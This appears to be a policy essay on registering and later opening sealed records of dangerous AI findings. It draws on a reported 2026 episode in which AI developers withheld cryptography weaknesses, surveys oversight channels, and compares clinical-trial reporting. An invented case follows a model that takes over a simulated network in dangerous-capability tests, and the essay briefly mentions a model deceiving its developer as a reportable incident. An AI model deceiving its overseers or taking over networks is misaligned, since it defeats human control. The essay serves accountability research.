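The US government issued two notices on 2 December. In the first, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's cyber office said the advances were not "an immediate and widespread threat". In the second, the NSA told the owners of classified and military systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Anthropic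 and OpenAI, backed the call that day.

Neither notice named an algorithm. Matishak and Martin (2026) wrote in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice research or something else. In its guidance, the NSA also told operators to remove several widely used encryption methods, but did not say that anyone had weakened them. At least one cryptographer studied that list for clues to the hidden discovery, so an official warning can reveal information about a withheld finding, as a developer's announcement can.

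Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said the discovery concerned algorithms now in use and was unrelated to the lattice research, but he did not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

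On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, had reported them "promptly", and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. The companies withheld their methods and discovery dates, and published no hash.

Investors sold bitcoin without waiting for the details. Its price fell almost 14% on 3 December, the day after the US notices, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). By 7 December it had lost 25% in five days, according to ABC News' *Why is bitcoin plunging?* (2026), so the companies' reassurance on the 5th had not ended the slide. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, blamed the lack of details for increasingly dire speculation online, including fears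 that banks were days or weeks from being exposed.

Registrars and evaluators should bar their staff from trading on what they read, as well as from leaking it. Anyone who knew of the finding on 1 December could have made a large profit by betting against bitcoin before it fell.

#### What the officials supplied

The agencies vouched that the discovery was real, that it affected cryptography in use, and that the public was in no immediate danger, none of which a hash can show. Their assurance is quite valuable because they have access to classified evidence and employ skilled cryptographers.

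However, the British confirmation may have only repeated the US assessment. Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and that questions about who made it should go to the NSA. Whitehouse did not say whether the NCSC had checked the mathematics itself.

The agencies also differed over what to do. The NSA wanted its most sensitive systems to start moving faster immediately. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should move by the end of 2030. NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research that Anthropic had reported. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that this research seems to be the published lattice papers, in which case NIST said nothing about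 the hidden findings.

None of the statements gives the number of steps an attack would take, and cryptographers call an algorithm "broken" after almost any attack that needs fewer steps than expected. Suppose an algorithm should take 2^128 steps to defeat. A method that took 2^100 would be a serious result, yet a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to run it. The same machine would finish a method that took 2^80 steps in two weeks. Both methods exploit a mathematical weakness, and the public can't tell which one the real findings more closely resemble.

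#### What a dated commitment would have added

A sealed record could have documented the attack's cost, the algorithms affected and each company's severity judgement before anyone knew how events would turn out. As things stand, if a rival publishes an attack in 2028, either company could claim to have found exactly the same attack or a much less serious one. If it had committed to a sealed record, it would have to open that record to prove its claim.

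A commitment would also make "promptly" checkable. Suppose a company had sealed its record on 10 August and the government had signed a receipt for the same hash on 14 August. Opening both would show that the company reported the record within four days of sealing it, though the discovery could be older. The public now knows only that the companies made their discoveries "in recent months". The companies could have kept the timestamps private until the opening, so the commitments need not have revealed the dates they wanted to hide.

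The companies say that they found weaknesses separately, but not whether they found the same ones. If they did, this is a case of rediscovery and a reason to expect a third finder soon. If each company had sealed a record of its findings, an evaluator could have compared the two, and the timestamps would have shown that neither company had rewritten its record after talking to the other.

Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. The companies' commitments could not answer that question. The NSA could show that it did only by opening a commitment it had made before the companies' reports arrived.

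A hash would not have calmed the markets either, because people wondering whether their bank was safe needed to know which algorithms were affected and how badly, and a hash reveals neither. Its main benefit would come years later, when people try to establish what the companies and the government knew.

The companies could still make a commitment. It would no longer prove that either had the result in the summer, but it would stop them from changing their accounts from now on.

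### Channels that already exist

The new AI laws mostly require developers to report incidents and summarise risks. These requirements may not cover a dangerous test result that has hurt nobody.

#### California and New York

Under California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include physical harm from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

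The December findings probably do not qualify, because researchers made them during tests and nobody was hurt. They fit better under another duty, which requires large developers to send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. But a summary can be vague, and the act gives the office no express power to demand the test records behind it.

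The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, although the office may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

One clause of SB 53 already comes close to a commit-and-reveal protocol. A developer may redact its published safety documents to protect public safety or national security, among other reasons. It must then describe the redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years. The clause gives readers no way to confirm in year four that the retained text is the same as in year one. They could do so if the published version included a hash of the unredacted text, made with a nonce.

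New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers less time. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, with amendments that set a start date of 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an AI oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. A specialised office like this could become a registrar more easily than an emergency-management agency could, provided it hires people who can read a technical record.

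A permanent register would not be secure in either state, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

#### The European Union

The EU has the strongest legal powers of any candidate. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused.

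Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model by the time they place it on the EU market. The report covers the model's risks, evaluations and safeguards, and they may redact it only where national security law requires. Deadlines for a first incident report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse or give misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AI Office staff and their experts must keep what they read confidential.

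The developer owes its model report when it releases the model in the EU, so a hazard that emerges in a model it never releases there may go unreported. If the US government had classified the December findings, the exception for national security law might also have allowed the developer to redact them from the report it sent to the AI Office. A hash of the unredacted report would still have made it possible to check later whether the passage the company eventually produced was the one it had redacted.

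#### Safety institutes

Government AI institutes have more technical skill than most regulators but less power over developers. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models under agreements with their developers, and no statute requires a company to give it a model or a finding. A developer could still voluntarily file a commitment with the institute, which could repeat a test and report on it.

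CAISI, part of NIST, has also relied on voluntary agreements. The companies' reports to it in 2026 suggest that developers will use such a channel even for very sensitive findings. But the companies also went to the NSA, and the NSA, not CAISI, issued the warning. A civilian institute that receives a report but cannot speak about it is of little use as a public registrar.

| Channel | What a developer may file | Who may read it | Can the body compel disclosure? |
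|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk | The emergency office, and officials it passes them to | The required reports, but not expressly the records behind them |
| New York, RAISE Act | Incident reports, from January 2027 | The state's new AI office | The required reports |
| EU AI Act and code | Model reports and incident reports | The AI Office and experts it appoints | Yes, including documents and access to the model |
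| UK AI Security Institute | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Institute staff, under the agreement | No |
| US CAISI | Whatever the developer agrees to share | CAISI staff, under the agreement | No |

None of these channels requires a commitment, so a developer that files a summary today could send a different "original" later. The simplest reform would be for each body to request a hash of the underlying record with the summary and return a signed receipt. The body would not need to read anything more, and the developer would not have to reveal any secrets.

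#### A coordinator for dangerous capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposed a channel for reporting findings rather than incidents. A "coordinator" would receive reports, whether voluntary or required by law, from anyone who discovered that a model could do something dangerous. It would assess each report and pass the important ones to defenders, such as the agencies responsible for the threatened systems, to give them as much time as possible to respond.

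The companies and agencies improvised something like this in 2026. The companies reported to two US bodies, the NSA briefed its British partner, and Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, says it was also briefed. But nobody outside knew the rules for who would be told of the finding or when, and Soghoian understands that those who did know were sworn to secrecy. With a standing coordinator, the government could have settled these rules beforehand.

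A coordinator needs the content of a finding immediately, while a registrar can begin with only its hash. Linking the two would therefore be sensible. The coordinator would check each report it received against the registered hash and sign a receipt. Defenders would get their warning, and later readers could confirm that the developer had given the government the information it claims to have given.

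Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes a more limited channel, in which AI developers tell each other about serious risks and ways to reduce them. The company modelled it on the disclosure of software flaws and was piloting it with other laboratories. The channel could help developers fix a shared problem quickly, but it would be a weak register because all the members might prefer to keep an embarrassing finding from the public.

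### Agencies that also use exploits

The NSA meets most of the criteria better than any other candidate. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test leading models and to handle an encryption crisis. It has experience guarding secrets from foreign spies, and the companies already report to it.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) fails the test of independence. It describes its work as covering both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and a flaw in a widely used cipher threatens its cybersecurity work but could help it gather intelligence. If the NSA held the register, it could read each finding first, use it against foreign targets and argue for keeping it sealed.

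Attackers who gained access to the register could also use the findings in it to cause harm. If it had held every flaw that Anthropic had reported by November 2026, it would have included details of about 4,450 that maintainers had not patched, although some of these are false alarms.

#### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government has a procedure for this conflict. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, when an agency discovers an unknown flaw, several agencies decide together whether to tell the maker or keep it secret for use in intelligence and law enforcement. In the version the White House published in 2017, an agency submits the flaw, other agencies say whether they have an interest, and a board weighs the danger to users against the value of exploiting it. The board includes the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, State and the Treasury,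 as well as the CIA. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

The process has features that a hazard register should copy, especially the annual review and the seats for civilian departments. But the NSA serves as its secretariat, and the public cannot tell how strongly the process favours disclosure. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, but not how many it kept secret. The 2017 charter also allows agreements with companies and foreign partners to restrict what the government discloses, which could affect a finding that a developer hands over in confidence.

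Soghoian thinks the scales are "tilted" towards secrecy. Outsiders cannot test that from the published number, but they could if the board committed to each decision. It could publish a root covering every flaw it had considered, then open the old entries once the flaws were harmless, without revealing which flaws the government holds now.

#### A first look for the NSA

The NSA's December 2026 proposals would bring it closer to being a registrar for cryptography. The agency is considering a rule requiring that it get a "first look" at any significant AI code-breaking result, and security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive work. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. VandeHei describes the NSA's existing scrutiny of unreleased models as, in some ways, "a secret regulatory regime".

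OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was rightly the government's role to decide "who sees what when". But Anthropic and OpenAI said in their joint statement that testing models for such weaknesses gives defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts believe controls on the research would harm national security.

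The NSA has a reasonable case for seeing findings early, because it can judge how soon a foreign government might exploit a weakness and it has to protect US systems. But seeing them first should not give it control over the record. A developer could time-stamp its commitment before sending the NSA anything. This would reveal nothing about the finding and would preserve the developer's account if the agency later disputed what it had received. The clearance rule would be a bigger problem, because it might exclude the independent evaluators who would otherwise inspect a sealed record.

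#### Would a civilian registrar be better?

A civilian registrar avoids the most direct conflict of interest because it has no spies who want to use the findings. It still faces pressure from intelligence agencies, since it belongs to the same government and often depends on their expertise. For example, NIST standardised a random-number generator with the NSA's help, then advised people to stop using it in 2013 after documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had put a back door in it.

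Britain has a similar problem. The NCSC is a defensive body, but it is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. It also depended on the NSA to learn of the December discovery.

Sharing the job between countries or institutions is a stronger answer. If opening a deposit takes three of five custodians, an intelligence agency that controls one of them can neither read the record alone nor stop the others from opening it. Inspectors from two countries that do not share intelligence would also give a better second opinion than the NCSC could. But governments will resist this for the most sensitive findings, and a developer may break the law by showing a foreign inspector something that its own government has classified.

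A registrar can most easily avoid a conflict of interest if its only task is to date commitments. A body that receives only hashes learns nothing it could exploit, so even an intelligence agency could do this safely. Most developers would still choose someone else, and they can because dating commitments takes few resources.

### Evaluators and private coordinators

Private organisations cannot force a developer to do anything it has not agreed to, but some now have better access than regulators do. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given access much like an employee's to six staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

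OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

Access of this kind suits inspection well because an embedded evaluator can watch a test while it runs, check the record before the developer seals it, and notice when a test that staff talk about is missing from the register. But an AI evaluator works under a contract that the company may decline to renew, whereas bank examiners work for a regulator with the power to punish the bank.

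A company could accept a harsh report but redact the one sentence that discloses that a finding exists. The contract should therefore list a few facts that the company may never redact: the hash, the date, whether the record matches the hash, and whether the evaluator confirmed the finding. These facts reveal almost nothing about a method. If the contract lets the company request delays, it should also set a maximum delay so that the company cannot block publication indefinitely.

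Evaluators could also use commitments to hold developers accountable for redactions. Suppose METR writes a report of 100 paragraphs and Anthropic redacts four. METR could hash each paragraph with its own nonce, build a Merkle tree and publish the root with the other 96 paragraphs. Readers could check that only four were missing and that nobody had reworded the rest. When the danger passed, METR could reveal the four one at a time, and readers could judge whether each redaction had been as narrow as Anthropic promised.

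Embedded evaluators are weaker on security and reach. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff is an easier target than an intelligence agency, which is a good reason for it to read records on the developer's premises and keep no copies. Neither arrangement covers the many developers elsewhere, including those in China, that have given no outsiders access.

#### CERT/CC

CERT/CC, a team at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. It takes reports from anyone, passes them to the affected companies, helps them agree on timing, and normally publishes 45 days after the first report even if there is no fix. It therefore has long experience of keeping secrets shared by rivals and publishing on dates that one of them dislikes, which are two of the hardest parts of a registrar's job.

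It has no power to compel a report, and its funding comes largely from the US government, so a determined administration could pressure it. Its 45-day limit suits software much better than biological methods. It looks like a good registrar for software flaws and a good model for registrars' procedures in other fields.

#### Panels of specialists

For mathematics, a panel of outside experts may be the best inspector. Before publishing its lattice research, Anthropic showed the results to the US government and the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a body of outside cryptographers. According to Soghoian, outside cryptographers have since judged the research interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. The public could read the papers and the assessment.

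No comparable assessment exists for the hidden findings, and people had much more information that week about the lattice papers. The comparison is not quite fair, because a published result is far easier to discuss than a secret one. But a panel could read a sealed record in private and publish a few sentences on the class of weakness, roughly what resources an attack would take and how quickly users should respond. Soghoian similarly proposes that the government brief cryptographers and allow them to talk, with NIST rather than the NSA speaking for the government.

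### Dividing the work

Since no candidate is strong on every test, a designer would do better to split the tasks than to search for a perfect registrar. For a finding like the one in December, the work might be divided like this:

| Task | Who could do it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Date the commitment | A public log, with copies in several countries | It knows nothing about the content |
| Inspect and attest | A panel of cryptographers and an embedded evaluator | They need permission to see the record, and perhaps clearances |
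| Warn defenders | A government coordinator, with the NSA's advice | The public has to trust its judgement of urgency |
| Keep the deposit | Several custodians who each hold a share of the key | They may all face pressure from one government |
| Enforce | The EU's AI Office, or a US body under a new law | No US body has the power yet |

For a biological finding, specialists in that field would replace the cryptographers, and IBBIS could manage access for researchers. For a software flaw, CERT/CC could do most of the work alone.

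With five bodies involved, however, each can assume that another is chasing an overdue record, and a developer can stall by telling each one that it is waiting for another. One body should therefore be responsible for tracking deadlines. The keeper of the public log is a natural choice, because it can see that an opening is late without reading the record. It should be required to publish that fact within a few days, even if the developer or the government asks it not to.

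A developer can adopt much of this without waiting for a law. Only enforcement has to come from the state, and in the United States the nearest substitute for now is a contract. A developer could agree in advance to let its custodians and evaluators announce a missed opening, and not to sue them for doing so.

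## One finding taken through the whole protocol, including a refusal to open

Larkfield, an invented AI developer, tests whether its newest model can take over a simulated company network. Under Larkfield's own policy, 20 successes in 100 attempts count as dangerous, and the model succeeds 28 times. The company registers the finding without announcing it. The entry is confidential, so the public sees only the registrar's monthly root.

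### From the setup to the check

| Date | Who acts | What is public | What someone could dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Larkfield fixes the test's setup and the danger threshold, and an outside service stamps their hash | Nothing | Whether the test and the threshold are sensible |
| 3–8 February | Larkfield runs the test while an embedded evaluator watches | Nothing | Individual grading decisions |
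| 9 February | Larkfield fixes the record and draws a nonce for the whole and for each part | Nothing | Whether the record leaves anything out |
| 10 February | Larkfield computes the commitment, and the outside service stamps it | Nothing | Whether Larkfield already knew of the danger from earlier tests |
| 15 February | Larkfield deposits the encrypted record with five custodians, and the evaluator confirms that it matches the commitment | Nothing | Whether the evaluator checked properly |
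| 16 February | The registrar signs a receipt for the hash, the deposit and the reveal triggers | Nothing until 1 March, when the registrar publishes its root | Very little, if both sides keep the receipt |
| 10 February 2028 | Reviewers read the record and renew its secrecy for six months | Nothing | Whether the danger justified the renewal |
| 5 June 2028 | The evaluator reports that a downloadable model has reached the threshold, and the registrar sets an opening date of 19 June | Nothing | Whether the evaluator ran the same test |
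| 15 June 2028 | Larkfield opens the description to everyone and the rest to the registrar and the evaluator | The claim, the score, the severity rating and the dates | Whether Larkfield should have published more |
| 30 June 2028 | The registrar checks the hash, and the evaluator reruns the test and gets 31 successes | Their signed findings | What the result says about real attacks |

On 15 June Larkfield publishes the description with its nonce, a list of the hashes of all the record's parts, and the nonce for that list. A reader can then check that the description's hash appears on the list, that the list and its nonce hash to the commitment, and that the commitment leads to the root through the neighbouring hashes the registrar supplies. If all three checks pass, Larkfield had written down its 28 successes and its severity rating at least 15 months before the evaluator found a public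 model that could do the same. The reader still has to take the evaluator's word that the transcripts support the score.

The check cannot settle whether 20 was the right threshold. A critic might argue that a model is already dangerous if it succeeds once in 20 attempts, because an attacker can keep trying.

### When the opening goes wrong

Suppose Larkfield cannot find the nonces in June 2028. The custodians' copy includes them, so the loss does little harm here. Without a deposited copy, outsiders could not tell a loss from a refusal, and the contract should treat the two alike unless the developer reported the loss before any trigger occurred. Reviewers can catch a loss early by having Larkfield recompute the hash from its stored files at the first review.

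If Larkfield produces a record that does not match, the list of parts can help locate what changed, perhaps a single transcript. If the list itself does not match, the custodians can decrypt their copies. If those match, Larkfield's own copy has changed since the deposit, and the registrar can use a custodian's copy instead. If all five copies are identical and carry Larkfield's signature but still do not match, the evaluator's statement of 15 February 2027 was wrong. Larkfield gets 14 days to find a matching record. After that, the registrar lists the entry as unopened, because a record that does not match is no evidence of what Larkfield knew in 2027.

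A record can also match its commitment even when a rerun of the test gives a different result. Any rerun score from about 16 to 40 is consistent with the original 28, so a score of 17 would support the record even though it falls below the danger threshold. The two runs together would give 45 successes in 200, or 22.5%, which is too close to the 20% threshold to show which side the true rate lies on, so they would not support Larkfield if it announced that the model was never dangerous. A score of 6 would be a real discrepancy. If the evaluator could find no innocent cause, it should publish separate verdicts that the record is authentic and that the result did not repeat. Its notes from February 2027 could still show whether the 28 successes happened.

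Suppose Larkfield withdraws the entry in October 2027, saying that the grader wrongly passed ten attempts, which leaves 18 successes, just under the threshold. The withdrawal should not cancel the opening. Larkfield should seal the correction under a second commitment linked to the first, and the evaluator should grade all 100 transcripts again. If the evaluator agrees about the ten but finds that the grader also wrongly failed eight others, the true count is 26, and Larkfield has corrected only the errors that counted against it.

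The trigger may cause the longest argument, because Larkfield can reasonably say that the public model was lucky. A model with a true success rate of 15% scores 20 or more in about 11% of runs, so if the evaluator tests ten such models once each, there is a 68% chance that at least one appears to reach the threshold. Requiring the same model to reach it twice in a row cuts that chance to about 11%. The contract should also name an arbitrator who rules within a few weeks, and the next review date limits how long a dispute can keep the record sealed.

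Someone other than the developer should declare that a trigger has occurred. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites a finding by Jones and colleagues that some researchers purposely left completed trials marked "ongoing" on a public register, so the results never became due.

Finally, suppose that Larkfield agrees that the trigger has occurred but still refuses to open. On 22 June, three days after the deadline, the registrar announces that Larkfield has an overdue entry from February 2027. Any two custodians can open the description, and any three can open the transcripts. Larkfield can still prevent a rerun because it alone holds the model's weights, but the deposit includes the evaluator's signed report of the original test, so the public can still learn what the claim was. Without the deposit, the registrar would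 have a 64-character hash but no documents to check against it.

### Why silence is the weak point

Binding stops a developer from opening its commitment to a different record, but *Modeling Bitcoin Contracts by Timed Automata* (2014) points out that a classical commitment scheme cannot force the committer to open the commitment at all.

The developer also decides whether to open the record after seeing how events turned out. If Larkfield had kept its model off the market, it would gladly open the record, which would make it look careful. But if it had released the model in April 2027 and criminals had used it to break into hospitals, it would have good reason to delay, because the record would show that it knew the risk.

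Readers can often infer a lot from a refusal to open a record. Suppose 100 records fall due, and developers refuse to open the 20 that would embarrass them. They open the rest, except for one or two whose files they have lost. Anyone who assumes that an unopened record is embarrassing will be right more than 90% of the time. But if another 24 records that would embarrass no one stay sealed because they are still too dangerous to open, the same assumption will be right less than half the time, and a developer with something to hide will be harder to identify.

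The registrar can prevent this by listing approved delays separately from refusals. Reviewers then have to be hard to fool, because a developer that gets an unjustified renewal escapes suspicion altogether.

### Clinical trials, where the law sets the date

Clinical trial registers offer evidence on how often people disclose results when a law requires it. In the United States, a 2007 act requires the sponsors of certain trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. A later rule clarified which trials the act covers, and the first results under that rule were due in January 2018. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day the results are late.

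DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, took the whole register as it stood on 16 September 2019, with 316,342 trials, and applied the rule's criteria to each one. They left out trials with official permission to delay, and trials whose status they could not establish from the public data. This left 4,209 trials with results due:

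| Outcome | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Reported late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not reported | 1,523 | 36.2% |

The share of trials reported on time had been flat since July 2018. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of reporting on time were about 12 times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for the smallest sponsors. The odds were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other sponsors outside government. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time share, at 31.4%.

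Newer figures are slightly better. In April 2026 the FDA reported that 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers had no results on the register. King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the agency did not state which period it had examined, so the drop from 36.2% may partly reflect a different selection of trials. Many trials also report late. *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols* cites research showing that only about half of trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health posted results on time between 2019 and 2022.

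Two counts of missing trial results from the same European register differ widely. *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* (Bruckner) describes a study of 234 trials with results due. Sponsors had reported 116 on time and 20 late, and had published nothing substantive for the other 98, or 42%. A few months later, the European Medicines Agency put the share of missing results below 10%. Some sponsors may have caught up by then. But *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) also notes that regulators do not seem to check whether uploaded documents contain everything the law requires, and that some of these documents lack basic outcome data. A hazard register would have the same problem if it marked a record as opened when a file arrived, before anyone had read the file.

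Unlike hazard findings, trial results are seldom dangerous to publish, so lawmakers could set one deadline for nearly everyone. Officials had approved delays for only 666 of the 4,875 trials that were otherwise due, about 14%. Developers would ask to delay a much larger share of hazard findings, often with good reason, and someone would have to judge each request.

Many sponsors are also small, and some may miss the deadline because they lack staff, not because they dislike the result. The strong record of experienced sponsors suggests that leading AI developers, which are few and rich, could do better than average. But evidence that a company knowingly released a dangerous model could hurt it more than most failed drug trials hurt their sponsors.

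Trial sponsors also do not seal their results in advance. When a trial is overdue, outsiders know that a result is missing but, unlike the custodians of a sealed record, they have no fixed copy to demand.

### Remedies for an unopened record

In a coin toss by post, a player who refuses to open the commitment loses. Readers could treat a developer the same way and assume that an unopened record holds whatever would embarrass the developer most. This assumption needs no law and costs nothing, but readers have to know roughly what the record is about. Larkfield's confidential entry has no public subject, so the registrar's overdue notice should state at least the severity rating. The rule is also harsh on a developer that has honestly lost its files.

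#### Public lists

A list of overdue entries lets readers see what to count. DeVito and colleagues built one for clinical trials, and the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* still tracks each trial and sponsor. There is little evidence that such lists change behaviour. The tracker was live in 2018, yet on-time reporting did not rise over the following year. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) describes a campaign that used the tracker to press 39 sponsors with poor records. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, but it might have risen without the campaign, and some sponsors' compliance fell.

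Lists are still useful because the other remedies depend on someone noticing the missed date. One national regulator in Europe told Bruckner's organisation, TranspariMED, that it could not identify any overdue results until the European agency fixed the problem in 2026.

#### Legal penalties

The FDA has barely used its power to punish. DeVito and colleagues estimated that it could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, and found no record that it had collected any. By July 2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight formal notices of noncompliance and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that two more companies received letters in October.

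The FDA (2024) explained its reluctance in a letter to campaigners. To impose a fine, it has to gather evidence and witnesses and prove the violation. The sponsor can demand a hearing before a judge, then appeal to a government board and then to a federal court. The agency prefers to seek voluntary compliance and save its staff for work that affects public health more directly.

The FDA's simpler enforcement measures seem to work when it uses them. According to the letter, all five of the formal notices the agency had sent by December 2023 led to a resolution. But Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies* counts only 232 preliminary warnings in 13 years, while the reminders the agency sent in March 2026 covered more than 3,000 trials. A sponsor that ignored the law was therefore unlikely to hear from the FDA, however large the possible fine.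 For a hazard register, a modest penalty that applies automatically looks better than a large one that an agency has to win in court.

#### Forfeited money

Blockchain protocols offer an automatic penalty. The committer puts up money and loses it if the deadline passes without an opening. Papers on the subject call this money a deposit, but "bond" avoids confusion with the deposited record. *Three-Party Integer Comparison and Applications* (2021) sets out the steps:

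1. The committer publishes a hash commitment on the blockchain, together with the bond.
2. If the committer opens the commitment there before the deadline, it gets the bond back.
3. If the deadline passes first, the recipient of the commitment can claim the bond.

No court has to act, and the committer cannot stall. But the second step puts the secret on a public blockchain, which would be reckless for most hazard findings. To avoid this, the software would have to release Larkfield's bond when the registrar signed a statement that it had privately received a matching record, so the penalty would again depend on the registrar's honesty. Neither the registrar nor the custodians should receive a forfeited bond, because they would profit from a failed opening.

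The bond also has to exceed what the developer gains by staying silent. If Larkfield expects to lose $200 million in sales once the record is opened, forfeiting a $10 million bond is cheaper than opening it. But a larger bond would tie up money for years, which might deter small developers from using the register. In the 2014 Bitcoin scheme, an honest committer never loses the bond as long as it still has the secret. A developer whose files were corrupted would lose as much as one that was hiding something.

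Custodians could post bonds too. In *Economically Viable Randomness* (2020), several parties hold shares of a secret, and all of them lose their bonds if the secret is not published in time. If any three of five custodians can recover a key, this happens only when at least three withhold their shares. Custodians who release their shares would then lose their bonds as well, which gives each one a reason to press the others but might discourage cautious organisations from serving.

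#### Opening by someone else

A fine or a forfeited bond punishes a developer for staying silent but does not produce the record. Custodians can produce it even if the developer has closed. The FDA's letter mentions cases that the agency dropped, without getting any results, because the company responsible was defunct.

Blockchain designers have used the same idea. *SoK: Preconfirmations* (2025) describes a protocol called mev-commit, in which a company that assembles blocks of transactions promises a user that it will meet certain conditions and publishes a commitment to that promise. If the company breaks the promise, it gains nothing by refusing to open the commitment, because the user can open it instead and prove the breach.

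Larkfield's custodians are in a similar position. They could open the deposit within days, while a contested fine might take years, so opening by custodians is the strongest remedy for anything in the deposit. It does not help with the weights, which Larkfield kept and for which it needs some other reason to cooperate.

Access to a market may be the best one. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials behind approved psychiatric and neurological drugs before and after the 2007 act. Sponsors posted results for 10 of the 101 earlier trials and for all 41 of the later ones, 32 of them within 30 days of the drug's approval. Other things changed over those years, and the sample is small. But these sponsors wanted the FDA's approval, which may explain why they posted results so much more reliably than sponsors in general. A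 regulator or a large customer could similarly refuse to accept safety claims about Larkfield's next model until the company lets the evaluator rerun the test on the old one.
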